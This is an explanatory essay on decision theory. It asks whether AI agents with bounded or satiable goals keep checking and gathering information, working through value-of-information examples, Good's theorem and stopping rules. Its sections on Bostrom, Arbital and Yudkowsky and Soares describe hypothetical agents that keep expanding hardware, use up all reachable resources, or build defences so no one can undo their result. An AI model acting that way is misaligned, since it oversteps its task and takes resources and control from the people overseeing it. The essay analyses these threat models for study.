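# Whether AI agents with satiable or bounded goals keep accumulating knowledge

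## Bounded goals, residual uncertainty and what information is worth

Much of the theory of artificial agents concerns goals with no natural end, such as making as many paperclips as possible. An agent instructed to make exactly one million paperclips, an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, can in principle finish, but whether it would then stop is disputed. The agent can never be quite certain that it has finished, and a little doubt may be reason enough to keep counting and testing. The dispute is over how much evidence an agent with a limited goal has reason to gather, and what, if anything, ends the search. It belongs mainly to decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, though experiments with trained AI agents now bear on it too.

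Suppose an agent's only job is to copy a folder of files onto a second disk. It has run the copy and, on its evidence, gives probability 0.99 to the copy being complete. The other 0.01 is its residual uncertainty, the probability it gives to the goal being unmet. It could compare the two folders file by file and, if they match, test the comparison program for bugs. Whether either check is worthwhile depends less on the size of the doubt than on what the agent could do about it.

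A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs, 2014) defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it. If a complete copy scores 1 and an incomplete one 0, then leaving the disk alone has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. A policy is a full plan for what to do in each circumstance, and an expected-utility maximiser picks the policy with the highest expected utility. When the only scores are 1 and 0, expected utility equals the probability of success, so a maximiser with this goal picks the policy most likely to succeed.

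### Four meanings of a limited goal

Writers on this subject call a goal limited, bounded or satisfiable in at least four senses, and an argument that holds for one sense can fail for another.

A bounded utility function scores outcomes on a scale with a ceiling, which the agent may approach without ever reaching. An agent that scores *n* paperclips at 1 − 1/*n* gets 0.9 for ten, 0.99 for a hundred and 0.999999 for a million. Every extra paperclip raises the score, but no number of them brings it to 1, so an agent with bounded utility can still always want more. Boundedness is also a very weak condition. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that if an agent faces only finitely many possible outcomes, its utilities are automatically bounded and can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, whatever its goal is.

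A satiable goal has a best possible score that some attainable outcome earns, such as 1 if the copy is complete and 0 if not. With a score of 1 − 1/*n*, a paperclip agent that is certain it has made a hundred paperclips is still 0.01 short of the bound, so it gains by making more. A copying agent that is certain the copy is complete has nothing to gain by doing anything. Once the copy is complete, only doubt about that can give the agent a reason to keep acting, which is why satiable goals are the interesting case for a question about knowledge.

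Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a finite task as a goal that an agent can meet as fully as possible within limited space, time and effort. Its main example shows that a satiable goal need not be a finite task. In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick maximises expected utility, and scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. Its probability that the cauldron is full never reaches exactly 1, since its cameras might be faulty, and another bucket of water might raise that probability slightly. The broomstick can therefore always do a little better by working harder, even though its goal concerns only one cauldron and one hour. Whether a goal is a finite task depends on the agent's decision rule as well as on the scoring.

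The last sense concerns that rule. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) summarises what the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing" as behaviour organised around an aspiration level instead of an optimum. An expected-utility satisficer accepts any policy whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. With Arbital's threshold of 0.95, the copying agent is already finished, since 0.99 is enough. The idea is old in AI planning. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes a standard class of problems in which the planner receives a success threshold, τ, and has to produce any plan that reaches the goal with at least that probability.

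A satiable goal, which puts a ceiling on utility, is easily confused with a satisficing rule, under which an agent settles for a given amount of expected utility. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) equates the two in a parenthesis, but its own example shows how they differ. A satisficer that values each paperclip at 1 and has a target of 9 is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. A maximiser with a bounded utility function might go on counting the ones it has. A reader's comment under the essay describes a case where the satisficer behaves more strangely than the maximiser. The satisficer would accept a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten, although the gamble will almost certainly produce nothing. An agent that maximises the expected value of "paperclips, up to nine" would turn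 the gamble down and make nine paperclips.

### Whether, how, and what might undo it

We also need to distinguish between kinds of knowledge. The copying agent might try to learn whether its copy is complete, how to make a complete one if it isn't, or what could later damage a complete copy.

Boutilier and colleagues distinguish "whether" from "how" in the actions a planner can use. Some actions make a proposition true, others tell the agent whether it is true, and a single action can do both. An agent that can make a proposition true may be unable to find out whether it is true. The goal refers to the real state of the disk, but the agent acts on its observations of the disk. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) concludes that a policy in such a setting can achieve its goal without the agent realising it.

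An agent benefits from knowing what might undo its work only if its goal requires the result to last. If it was told to have a complete copy on the disk at noon, then once noon has passed it has no use for knowing about a clean-up script that runs at midnight. But if the copy must still exist on Friday, the chance that the script deletes it is part of the residual uncertainty, and the agent has a reason to find out about scripts, failing disks and colleagues short of storage space. A goal of achieving and maintaining a state therefore gives the agent far more to find out than a goal of only achieving it, even though both are scored 1 or 0.

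### The value of information

Decision theory has a standard measure of what a piece of evidence is worth to an agent. Write *s* for a signal the agent might see, *a* for an action and EU for expected utility. The value of information is

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \text{EU}(a \mid s)\Big] - \max_a \text{EU}(a)$$

The right-hand term is the best the agent can do if it chooses now. The left-hand term is the average of the best it can do after each possible signal, weighted by the signal's probability. The difference is what the agent gains by choosing after it sees the evidence instead of before. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the same difference, with the agent's beliefs updated by Bayes's rule. It treats the left-hand term as a benchmark that no agent seeing the same signals can beat on average; an agent that misreads its evidence will get less.

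The measure covers only how useful information is for achieving the agent's goal. Skyrms (1990), in *The Value of Knowledge*, first allows that knowledge may be an end in itself, then turns to the knowledge people seek in order to decide well. An agent built to value learning for its own sake would have a further reason to learn, which the formula leaves out, but that value would be an addition to its goal, and the copying agent doesn't have it.

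### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page note proving that this number cannot be negative for an ideal agent. Free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an expected-utility maximiser that sees the evidence before choosing. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should use the probability based on a lot of evidence rather than the one based on a little, if both are correct relative to their evidence. Torsell finds a close forerunner of Good's proof in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved a version in the 1920s, in a manuscript published decades later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

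The proof is short. Suppose the signal can take values *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. An agent that chooses now must pick one action for all of them, so its best result is the maximum of an average:

$$\max_a \sum_k P(s_k)\,\text{EU}(a \mid s_k)$$

An agent that looks first can pick a different action for each value, so its result is an average of maxima:

$$\sum_k P(s_k)\,\max_a \text{EU}(a \mid s_k)$$

The average of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages, because the patient agent can still choose the hasty agent's action after every signal, and departs from it only when another action is at least as good. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare a government that chooses one tax regime for the whole United States with a government that chooses the best regime for each state. The second government does at least as well in every state, so it does at least as well in total.

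The proof makes no assumption about whether the utility function is bounded or the goal is satiable, so it applies equally to the copying agent and to an agent that wants endless paperclips. But the inequality is weak, so the information may add nothing. Torsell's condition for a strict gain is that the best action must not be the same for every possible result. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) infers from a version of the theorem that buyers who can inspect information at no cost will want to inspect "more and more at each step". This goes a little further than the mathematics, under which such a buyer has no reason to refuse another look but has a reason to take one only when it might change the purchase.

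The theorem also rests on several assumptions, some of them strong.

The theorem requires the evidence to be free, and Ahmed and Salow stress that this means getting it takes no money or time and doesn't keep the agent from doing anything else. Tarsney, who uses the theorem to argue that information is useful for nearly any final goal, concedes that information is never or almost never literally free.

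Checking a fact must not change it. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked for the last time whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says yes, he lit it a little while ago to make sure. Many real tests also affect what they check, and a file comparison that puts heavy wear on an old disk is a mild example.

The agent must also be sure that it will revise its probabilities by Bayes's rule and then choose the best act. Someone who expects to misread a result, or to panic at it, may do better not to look. And the agent's choices must not alter the probabilities of the relevant states. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists this act–state independence among the theorem's requirements and notes that it can fail in games, where other players respond to what the agent does. In a counterexample from Schwarz's *Counterexamples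 to Good's Theorem*, a reliable predictor has put less money on the table if it foresaw that the agent would look out of the window, so the agent does better not to look.

The subtlest assumption is that the agent knows exactly what evidence it has received. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand and sixty possible positions, which a viewer can read only to within one position either way. If the hand points to 53, the viewer learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the evidence favours "even" although the truth is odd, and the reverse holds for even positions. Suppose the viewer can buy a bet on odd and a bet on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. Neither is worth buying before looking, but after looking the viewer buys the one that loses. Philosophers disagree about whether perception ever works this way. A software agent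 that logs its sensor readings and reasons from the log should avoid the problem, because it can tell one reading from another. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) shows that the theorem also fails for some agents with imprecise probabilities, whose degrees of belief are not single numbers.

None of this applies to the copying agent as described so far, because its probabilities are precise, its disk is sturdy and nobody is predicting its behaviour.

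### The copying agent, worked through

In this example, the agent's only remedy is to run the whole copy again. This is certain to leave a complete copy but lowers the agent's utility by 0.02, say because the run ties up the machine for an hour. Leaving the disk alone has an expected utility of 0.99, while copying again has 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. Without further evidence, the agent leaves the disk alone.

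If the agent can first run a perfect check that doesn't lower its score, there is a 0.99 probability that it finds a complete copy, does nothing and scores 1. There is a 0.01 probability that it finds a gap, copies again and scores 0.98. Its average score with the check is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.9998. Without the check the average is 0.99, so the check is worth 0.9998 − 0.99 = 0.0098.

Now suppose someone has wiped the original folder, so no remedy exists. The same perfect check would still settle the doubt, but it would be worth 0 because the agent would do nothing whatever the result.

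A check that is right only 60% of the time, whatever the state of the disk, is also worth 0 even when the remedy is available, for a different reason. The check reports a gap with probability 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.402, and nearly all of those reports are false alarms. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the copy is incomplete given a bad report is 0.006 / 0.402, or about 1.5%. The remedy pays only when that chance is above 2%. So the agent leaves the disk alone after a good report and leaves it alone after a bad one, and it might as well not have looked. (Two independent checks of this quality that both came back bad would bring the chance to 2.2%, so a run of weak checks can have a value that no single one has.)

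The value of the information stays at zero as accuracy rises from 60% to about 67%, the point at which a bad report first raises the chance of failure to 2%. Above that, the value increases until accuracy reaches 100%.

| Accuracy of the check | Chance of a bad report | Chance of failure after a bad report | Best action after a bad report | Worth of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 100% | copy again | 0.0098 |
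| 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | copy again | 0.0068 |
| 70% | 30.4% | 2.3% | copy again | 0.0009 |
| 60% | 40.2% | 1.5% | leave alone | 0 |

On a graph of the agent's best expected utility against the probability of failure, the line slopes down from 1 to 0.98 as that probability rises from 0 to 2%, then stays flat because the agent would copy again. Evidence replaces one belief with a spread of possible beliefs that has the same average. The 60% check spreads 1% into 1.5% and 0.7%, both on the sloping part. That part is straight, so the average utility at those two beliefs equals the utility at 1%, and the check is worth nothing. A check has value only if it can move the agent's belief past 2%. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) states that the best attainable expected utility is always a convex function of the agent's beliefs, one that bends upwards or runs straight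 but never bends downwards, so the value of information is never negative.

The value of a check depends on how much utility the agent loses by copying again. If it lost only 0.001, the agent would copy again at once without checking, for an expected utility of 0.999. A perfect check would add only about 0.00099 by avoiding an unnecessary run. If copying again lost no utility, the check would be worth nothing. Checking is worth most, 0.0099, when the loss is 0.01 and the agent is indifferent between copying again and leaving things alone. Arbital's broomstick pours more water instead of looking into the cauldron for the same reason, because an agent gains little from knowing whether more effort is necessary when that effort loses no utility and can do no harm.

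The value of knowing how to fix a failure depends on knowing whether there is one. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that it has finished, and it has two recovery tools, each of which lowers its utility by 0.02 when run. Only one works, the agent cannot tell which, and it has time to use only one. Learning which tool works is worth nothing alone, because the agent is too confident to run either. A perfect check of the disk alone is worth 0.0048, since the agent would still have to guess between the tools if the check found a failure. Together, the two pieces of information are worth 0.0098. An agent that is nearly sure it has finished may therefore have no reason to study repair until a check finds a failure.

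In all of these variants, evidence has instrumental value only if some possible result would change what the agent does. Uncertainty alone does not give it value, since the residual uncertainty was 0.01 both when the perfect check was worth 0.0098 and when the same check was worth nothing.

If a goal scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, information can be worth no more than the agent's residual uncertainty. No evidence can raise expected utility above 1, and an agent that is 99% sure of success already has an expected utility of 0.99 if it does nothing more. Further checking or study, however thorough, can therefore add at most 0.01. This limit holds only if the 0.01 covers every way of failing, including the chance that something later undoes the work.

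Utility has no absolute unit, so a limit of 0.01 is small only in comparison with something else the agent cares about, such as the machine time a check uses. An agent that assigns success a utility of a million instead of 1, and scales its other utilities to match, makes all the same choices, yet its perfect check is worth 9,800. An agent whose utility function contains only the copy has nothing to weigh against the value of a check.

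## The argument that checking never ends

The best-known argument for endless checking concerns an agent of this kind, which has one task and no reason not to check. In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom first gives the agent the goal of making at least one million paperclips. He concludes that it would keep making paperclips, rather than build a factory, make a million and halt as one would like. The agent can judge how many it has made only through fallible perception, so a sensible Bayesian agent never gives exactly zero probability to having fallen short. Each extra paperclip makes success very slightly more probable, and the agent loses nothing by continuing.

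An obvious repair is to ask for exactly one million paperclips, so that making even one too many would be a failure. Bostrom answers that the agent would then stop producing and start checking. It could repeatedly count the paperclips and inspect each one against the design specification. It could also build computing hardware without limit to help it think of obscure ways it might have failed, such as having hallucinated making the paperclips or having false memories of it. Bostrom thinks a wider target, anything from 999,000 to 1,001,000, fails in the same way, because the agent cannot be certain of having hit that either.

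According to the endless-verification argument, an agent that is never certain of success always does better by checking its success or securing it further. Bostrom writes more cautiously that the agent would "quite possibly always" expect more utility from continuing than from halting. He also exempts agents with a special kind of motivation, or with a penalty for wide-ranging effects on the world. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, omits the hedge and states that an agent that appears to have ten paperclips always gains more by seeking certainty than by stopping.

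### The broomstick and the pink car

Arbital's broomstick, which goes on filling a full cauldron, follows the same reasoning in a more mathematical form. The starting point is Cromwell's rule, that no empirical claim should get a probability of exactly 1 or exactly 0. (The name comes from Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken.) Ordinary evidence cannot get an agent round the rule. Write *F* for failure, *S* for success and *e* for a piece of evidence. By Bayes's rule,

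$$\frac{P(F\mid e)}{P(S\mid e)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(e\mid F)}{P(e\mid S)}$$

If the same evidence could have appeared after the task had failed, the last ratio is above zero. A cauldron that looks full is evidence of this kind. Multiplying positive odds by positive ratios never gives zero, however many times the agent does it.

Arbital infers from this that there may be an infinite series of policies, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each taking more effort and having slightly higher expected utility than the one before. The broomstick can then improve on any policy until it reaches the most effort it can exert. Without that limit, no policy would have the highest expected utility, so a maximiser would have no best policy to choose. The prediction that the agent uses everything it has therefore assumes that its resources are finite.

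The gains in such a series must shrink, because their sum cannot exceed the broomstick's remaining uncertainty. The difficulty, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky puts it in his lecture slides *AI Alignment* (2016), is that a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron has a higher expected utility than a 99.9% chance.

Nate Soares, then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the same cauldron example in a talk at Google. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, grants that the goal looks limited, since the broomstick gets no extra points for extra buckets, but says the trouble comes from maximising the expected score. The broomstick doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser. In Soares's version, it searches for as long as it can and takes the best action it has found, which is enough to keep it going if it has spare resources.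 A programmer can also write the search so that it never stops out of boredom.

LessWrong's *Mild optimization*, an entry on an online forum about rationality and AI, uses a car instead of a cauldron. The agent's utility is 1 if it has painted at least one car pink and 0 otherwise. It ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance, and if turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes success even slightly more likely, it ranks that highest. According to the entry, an agent will use up all the energy in the universe if, for every prospect it might settle for, there is a better one that takes one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule) to bring about. Such an agent would never stop early, but uncertainty alone isn't enough to meet this condition, because each extra erg must also raise the probability of success.

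### Which premise carries the weight

Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility.
2. No evidence it can get makes it certain that it has met its goal.
3. At every point, some further act open to it would raise the probability that it meets the goal.
4. Nothing in the goal counts against effort, so the agent gives up no utility by acting.

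If all four premises hold, the agent never prefers stopping to continuing. The examples of faulty cameras and false memories mostly illustrate premise 2, but the argument depends more on premise 3. Premise 3 implies premise 2, because if some act can always raise the probability of success, that probability must be below 1. The converse fails when an agent is uncertain but can't do anything about it, as when someone has wiped the original folder that the copying agent would need to check.

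Under premise 4, even an improvement of 10⁻³⁰ justifies another test if the alternative is worth nothing. Bostrom stated this condition explicitly in an earlier version of the example with 32 paperclips, where the agent keeps testing as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. Premise 1 makes the agent act on such tiny differences, which Arbital's satisficing broomstick would ignore.

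Bostrom considers an agent that cares only about its own reward signal and can think of no further way to protect it. He writes that such an agent could still expand its hardware and search for new ideas. More thinking is nearly always possible, and to dismiss it as useless the agent would have to be certain that it would turn up nothing, which would violate Cromwell's rule. This is a good reason to expect that some chance of improvement always remains, but a weaker reason to expect a gain on average, since building hardware might also do damage.

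Premise 3 faces a problem even when checking is free and harmless. Suppose the agent that must make exactly one million paperclips starts with a 10% chance that its total is wrong. Its counting machine is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, and altering the pile corrects a wrong total but spoils a right one. One count that confirms the total lowers the chance of error to 0.11%, and a second lowers it to 0.0011%. A third count, taken alone, is then worth nothing, because it cannot change what the agent does. Even if it indicated a wrong total, the chance of error would only return to 0.11%, and altering the pile would almost certainly spoil a correct total.

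The agent can gain from a longer plan, in which it counts three more times and alters the pile only if all three counts come out badly. This raises its probability of success by 0.00001, which removes nearly nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. A maximiser compares whole policies, so it takes this gain into account. Each reassuring count adds one to the number of bad counts needed to change its mind, so the shortest useful plan gets longer, but in this example a useful plan always exists.

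The example depends on the errors being independent. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the pile contains an object the camera mistakes for a paperclip, recounting with the same camera will never reduce that chance. The agent needs a different kind of evidence, which it could get by weighing the objects or testing the camera. Bostrom's list progresses in the same way, from counting to inspecting to thinking about failures the agent hasn't yet imagined. An agent that keeps reducing its doubt must therefore keep finding new sources of evidence, so the argument predicts that it will accumulate varied knowledge, not just a long record of identical tests.

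The possibility of hallucination gives the argument only limited support. If the agent worries that its memory of making the paperclips is false, it can go and look at them. But if it is hallucinating now, its recounts are part of the hallucination, and its repairs may be too. This doubt can keep the probability of success below 1 forever without giving the agent anything to do. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on some other doubt that the agent can still reduce.

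### Learning, repeating and guarding

An agent that is unsure whether it has achieved its goal can learn more, repeat the work or guard the result. How much knowledge it seeks depends on which of these its goal rewards, and small changes in the goal's wording make a large difference.

Suppose each paperclip has an independent 1% chance of being defective. An agent that needs at least a million sound paperclips can make 1,011,000, about 1% more than it needs, instead of inspecting any. It can expect 1,000,890 sound ones, with a standard deviation of about 100, so its chance of falling short is far below one in a trillion.

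An agent that needs exactly a million sound paperclips has no such option. Without inspection, its best plan is to make about 1,010,100 paperclips. The expected number of sound ones is then almost exactly a million, but the probability of getting exactly a million is only 0.4%. Nearly all of its chance of success therefore depends on finding out which paperclips are sound and counting them. With Bostrom's range of 999,000 to 1,001,000, the same uninspected batch would almost certainly succeed, because each limit is ten standard deviations away. The agent would no longer need to learn about ordinary defects, but it could still have doubts that affect the whole batch at once, such as whether it misread the specification.

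Such doubts also limit how much extra production helps the "at least" agent. If its machine may be set to the wrong gauge, another ten thousand paperclips from the same machine could all be defective, so the agent has to measure a paperclip or find a second machine.

The broomstick also has an "at least" goal, so it can add water instead of gaining knowledge. Soares has it pour more in case the cauldron has a leak, or in case "fullness" requires water slightly above the brim. An extra bucket addresses both possibilities without the broomstick learning anything about either. It could find a leak by inspecting the cauldron, but inspection wouldn't settle what counts as full, because that depends on what the instruction means.

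This changes if the agent's own goal counts overfilling as harm. In his slides, Yudkowsky contrasts the broomstick's scoring with a human's, which would include −10 for a flooded workshop. If the broomstick's goal included that penalty, and one more bucket in a full cauldron would cause a flood, pouring would be worthwhile only if the broomstick were more than about 91% sure that the cauldron was *not* full. A broomstick that was 99.9% sure the cauldron was full would look before it poured. The penalty discourages flooding, but it also gives the broomstick a new reason to gather evidence.

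The pink-car agent can likewise paint more cars instead of examining the first one, since any pink car will do. An agent that cares only that one particular car is red doesn't have that option. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that such an agent could spend extra energy making sure that the car was red and build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

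Guarding makes sense only if the car has to stay red, and then the agent has more to find out, as with the copy that had to last until Friday. If it must keep the car red forever, it faces new threats each day and can learn little about them from yesterday's inspection. Yudkowsky and Soares even consider aliens who might arrive millions of years from now. Premise 3 is easiest to believe for goals like this, because new doubts arise as fast as the agent settles old ones.

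### Free information in Tarsney's model

Tarsney's analysis of which means are useful for nearly any goal formally supports part of the argument. His agents maximise expected utility, with utilities between 0 and 1. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it can bring about. Free information may add lotteries to this set but never shrinks it. The ceiling on utility doesn't affect this result, which is closely related to Good's theorem.

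Tarsney then asks what an agent would choose if nobody knew its goal. He draws its utility function at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, rules out no pattern of preferences and gives zero probability to an agent that is indifferent to everything. An agent that rates two options equally picks between them at random. A means is convergent if such agents tend to choose it, and Tarsney defines three strengths of this tendency. The table applies them to a choice between positions A and B.

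| Strength of convergence | What the random agent does | Relation between the lotteries that secures it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | is at least as likely to choose A as B | A offers every lottery that B offers |
| Strict | is more likely to choose A than B | A offers all of B's lotteries and some others |
| Absolute | chooses A with probability 1 | A extends B's lotteries in every direction |

Tarsney can guarantee only that free information won't shrink an agent's set of available lotteries, because the information may not bear on anything the agent can do. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, and the result depends on a hidden coin. One button gives an apple on heads and a pear on tails, and the other does the reverse. If the agent presses without looking at the coin, it faces a 50–50 lottery whichever button it picks. If it looks first, it can be certain of getting whichever fruit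 it chooses, so looking enlarges its set of lotteries. The agent gains if it prefers one fruit to the other, and gains nothing if it likes them equally. If both buttons always give an apple, looking adds no lotteries, and the agent is indifferent to looking whatever its goal.

Premise 3 says that a further act always helps, which is a stronger claim than the guarantee that further information never hurts. An agent can stop looking after one glance and still satisfy that guarantee. Tarsney's decision trees are also finite, so they contain no infinite series of checks. But when information does extend an agent's lotteries in every direction, any agent in his model that is not indifferent to everything would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

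Another of Tarsney's proofs shows that satiable agents can differ in what they need. He compares the ability to rule out one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely, with the ability to make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. Suppose there are ten outcomes. An agent that scores nine of them 1 and the tenth 0 does best to rule out the tenth, which gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 11/12 from making a good outcome more likely. An agent that scores only one outcome 1 and the rest 0 does best to make that outcome more likely, which gives it an expected utility of 3/12, compared with 1/9 from ruling out a bad one. Both agents are satiable, but the first has more use for knowledge of the one thing that could go wrong, and the second for knowledge of how to bring about the one thing it wants.

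### One unsatisfied preference among many

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI with many preferences might never be fully satisfied, even if most of them were easy to satisfy. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but doesn't hoard canisters once there is enough oxygen. The same person may also want to keep improving the world for as long as there are easy ways to do it. Together the two preferences are insatiable, because further effort can still serve the second after the first is satisfied. They argue that an AI would likewise never be fully satisfied if it had even one insatiable preference, one goal it was never certain it had met, or one thing it wanted to defend until the end of time.

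The arithmetic is right for preferences that simply add up, and the argument gets stronger as the number of preferences grows. If an agent had fifty preferences, each with an independent 5% chance of being impossible to satisfy, the chance that at least one was impossible would be about 92%. In a companion piece, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe this kind of reasoning as an attempt at a valid simplification of a deeper claim, that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing a little and then stopping. The deeper claim is a prediction about how very capable AI systems will turn out, and the arithmetic doesn't establish it.

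However, an agent with unsatisfied preferences won't necessarily keep learning. Suppose the copying agent also prefers that its machine stand idle for as many hours as possible. No number of idle hours is ever enough, so its preferences as a whole never saturate. But every check uses up idle time, so the insatiable preference is a reason to check less.

Or suppose the second preference is an insatiable one for printing stamps. The agent has a million hours to divide between printing and checking the copy. Each hour of printing adds 0.000001 to its utility. Each check takes an hour and, with any repair it leads to, halves the remaining doubt, which starts at 0.01. The thirteenth check adds about 0.0000012, more than an hour of printing does, but the fourteenth adds only about 0.0000006. So the agent stops checking after the thirteenth and prints stamps for the rest of its million hours. The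 insatiable preference makes premise 4 false because checking now takes time away from printing.

The agent may still have reason to learn a great deal if a better press for printing stamps is possible, but otherwise it has little left to find out. A million hours of printing are worth 1 in total, so a discovery that speeds up the press by 1% near the start is worth about 0.01, as much as removing all the original doubt about the copy. But the agent would then be studying how to print faster, and no longer whether its copy is complete.

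An AI that can never be sure it has met its goal has a more direct reason to seek evidence, but this argument needs the same premises as the one about Bostrom's single-goal agent. The agent must still be able to reduce some of its remaining doubt, and doing so must not interfere with its other preferences. Each added preference makes the second condition harder to satisfy, which is a problem for an argument that relies on the agent having many.

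## The reply that costs and risks bring checking to an end

The stamp-printing agent stopped after thirteen checks, while it still had some doubt about its copy, because another hour of checking would have taken an hour away from printing. A general reply to the endless-verification argument starts from cases like this one. When a goal's best score is 1, each good check leaves less doubt to remove, but the next check may use just as much time or other resources. If checking uses up anything the agent cares about, the next check will eventually not be worth doing, even though the agent could still reduce its doubt.

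This reply denies premise 4 of the argument, that the agent gives up no utility by acting. A variant denies premise 3, that some further act always makes success more likely, on the ground that checks can do damage.

### When to stop looking

Statisticians worked out the theory in the 1940s. Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis for industrial quality control, where an inspector can test items one at a time and stop as soon as the results are clear enough. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, put the losses from a wrong final decision and the cost of experimentation into a single problem. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, had treated the general case, in which the agent decides at each stage whether to stop and take a definite action or to pay for another observation. Write *b* for the agent's current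 belief, *b′* for its belief after one more observation, *c* for the cost of that observation and *U*(*b*) for the best expected utility it can get by acting at once. The value of its position is then

$$V(b)=\max\Big\{U(b),\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(b')\big]-c\Big\}$$

The agent stops when the first term is at least as large as the second. Because *V* appears on both sides, the value of an observation includes the option of making another one afterward.

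Heesen (2013), in *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, calculates when a scientist who starts at even odds on a proposition should stop observing. Each observation costs *c* and points to the truth with a fixed probability above one half, and a wrong conclusion costs β. The best policy is to keep observing until one side leads by a certain number of observations. If β is at most thirteen times *c*, the scientist should make at most one observation. If β is a hundred times *c*, waiting for a lead of more than four is never worthwhile, however reliable the observations are. With observations that are right 90% of the time, Heesen's formula gives a required lead of two when β is a hundred times *c*, seven when it is a million times *c*, and ten when it is a billion times *c*.

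If β were a hundred times *c*, a scientist who began 99% sure would make no observations, because even a perfect observation would save only 1% of β on average, which equals *c*.

### Four checks or seven

The same reasoning applies to the copying agent, which again starts with a 0.01 probability that its copy is incomplete. Each check independently finds 90% of the remaining faults and never raises a false alarm. The agent can repair a fault only after a check finds it, and the repair costs nothing. A complete copy is worth 1.

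After *n* checks, the chance of an undiscovered failure is 0.01 × 0.1ⁿ. The first check therefore adds 0.009 to the agent's expected utility, and each later check adds a tenth as much as the one before. Suppose the effort of each check also lowers expected utility by 0.000001, one millionth of the goal's value. The agent stops after four checks, because the fourth adds 0.000009 and a fifth would add only 0.0000009. The chance that its copy is incomplete is then about one in a million. If the effort of each check lowers expected utility by only a billionth of the goal's value, the agent stops after seven.

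For an initial doubt *p* and checks that each find a share *q* of the remaining failures, the number of checks is

$$n^*=\left\lfloor 1+\frac{\log(pq/c)}{\log\big(1/(1-q)\big)}\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, and *c* is small enough for the first check to be worthwhile. The cost appears only inside a logarithm. With *q* at 90%, the agent makes one more check each time the cost falls to a tenth.

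| Cost of a check, as a share of the goal's value | Checks that find 50% | Checks that find 90% | Checks that find 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| one thousandth | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| one millionth | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| one billionth | 23 | 7 | 4 |
| one trillionth | 33 | 10 | 5 |

The logarithm also appears outside this example. In *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, Moscarini and Smith (2002) study an agent that decides in advance how many independent signals to buy. The gap between the value of *n* signals and the value of perfect information shrinks roughly like ρⁿ, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for less informative signals. (In the copying example, the corresponding factor is 0.1.) When the price per signal is low, the agent buys about log(price)/log ρ signals, so, as in the table, it buys more signals when each one is less informative.

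*Stopping rules for proofreading* (2016) analyses a problem similar to the copying problem. A manuscript has an unknown number of misprints. Each reading costs a fixed amount and independently catches each remaining misprint with some probability, and every misprint left at the end also has a cost. If the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, the best rule is to fix the number of readings in advance, because the number of misprints already found gives no information about how many are left.

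An agent doesn't need an exact prior to decide that more checking costs too much. In *How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling*, Adusumilli (2025) considers an experimenter who chooses between two treatments and tries to minimise the worst possible regret, the shortfall from the best available result. The experimenter still has an optimal time to stop, and Adusumilli shows that the same policies stay optimal for a wide range of outcome distributions as sampling costs approach zero.

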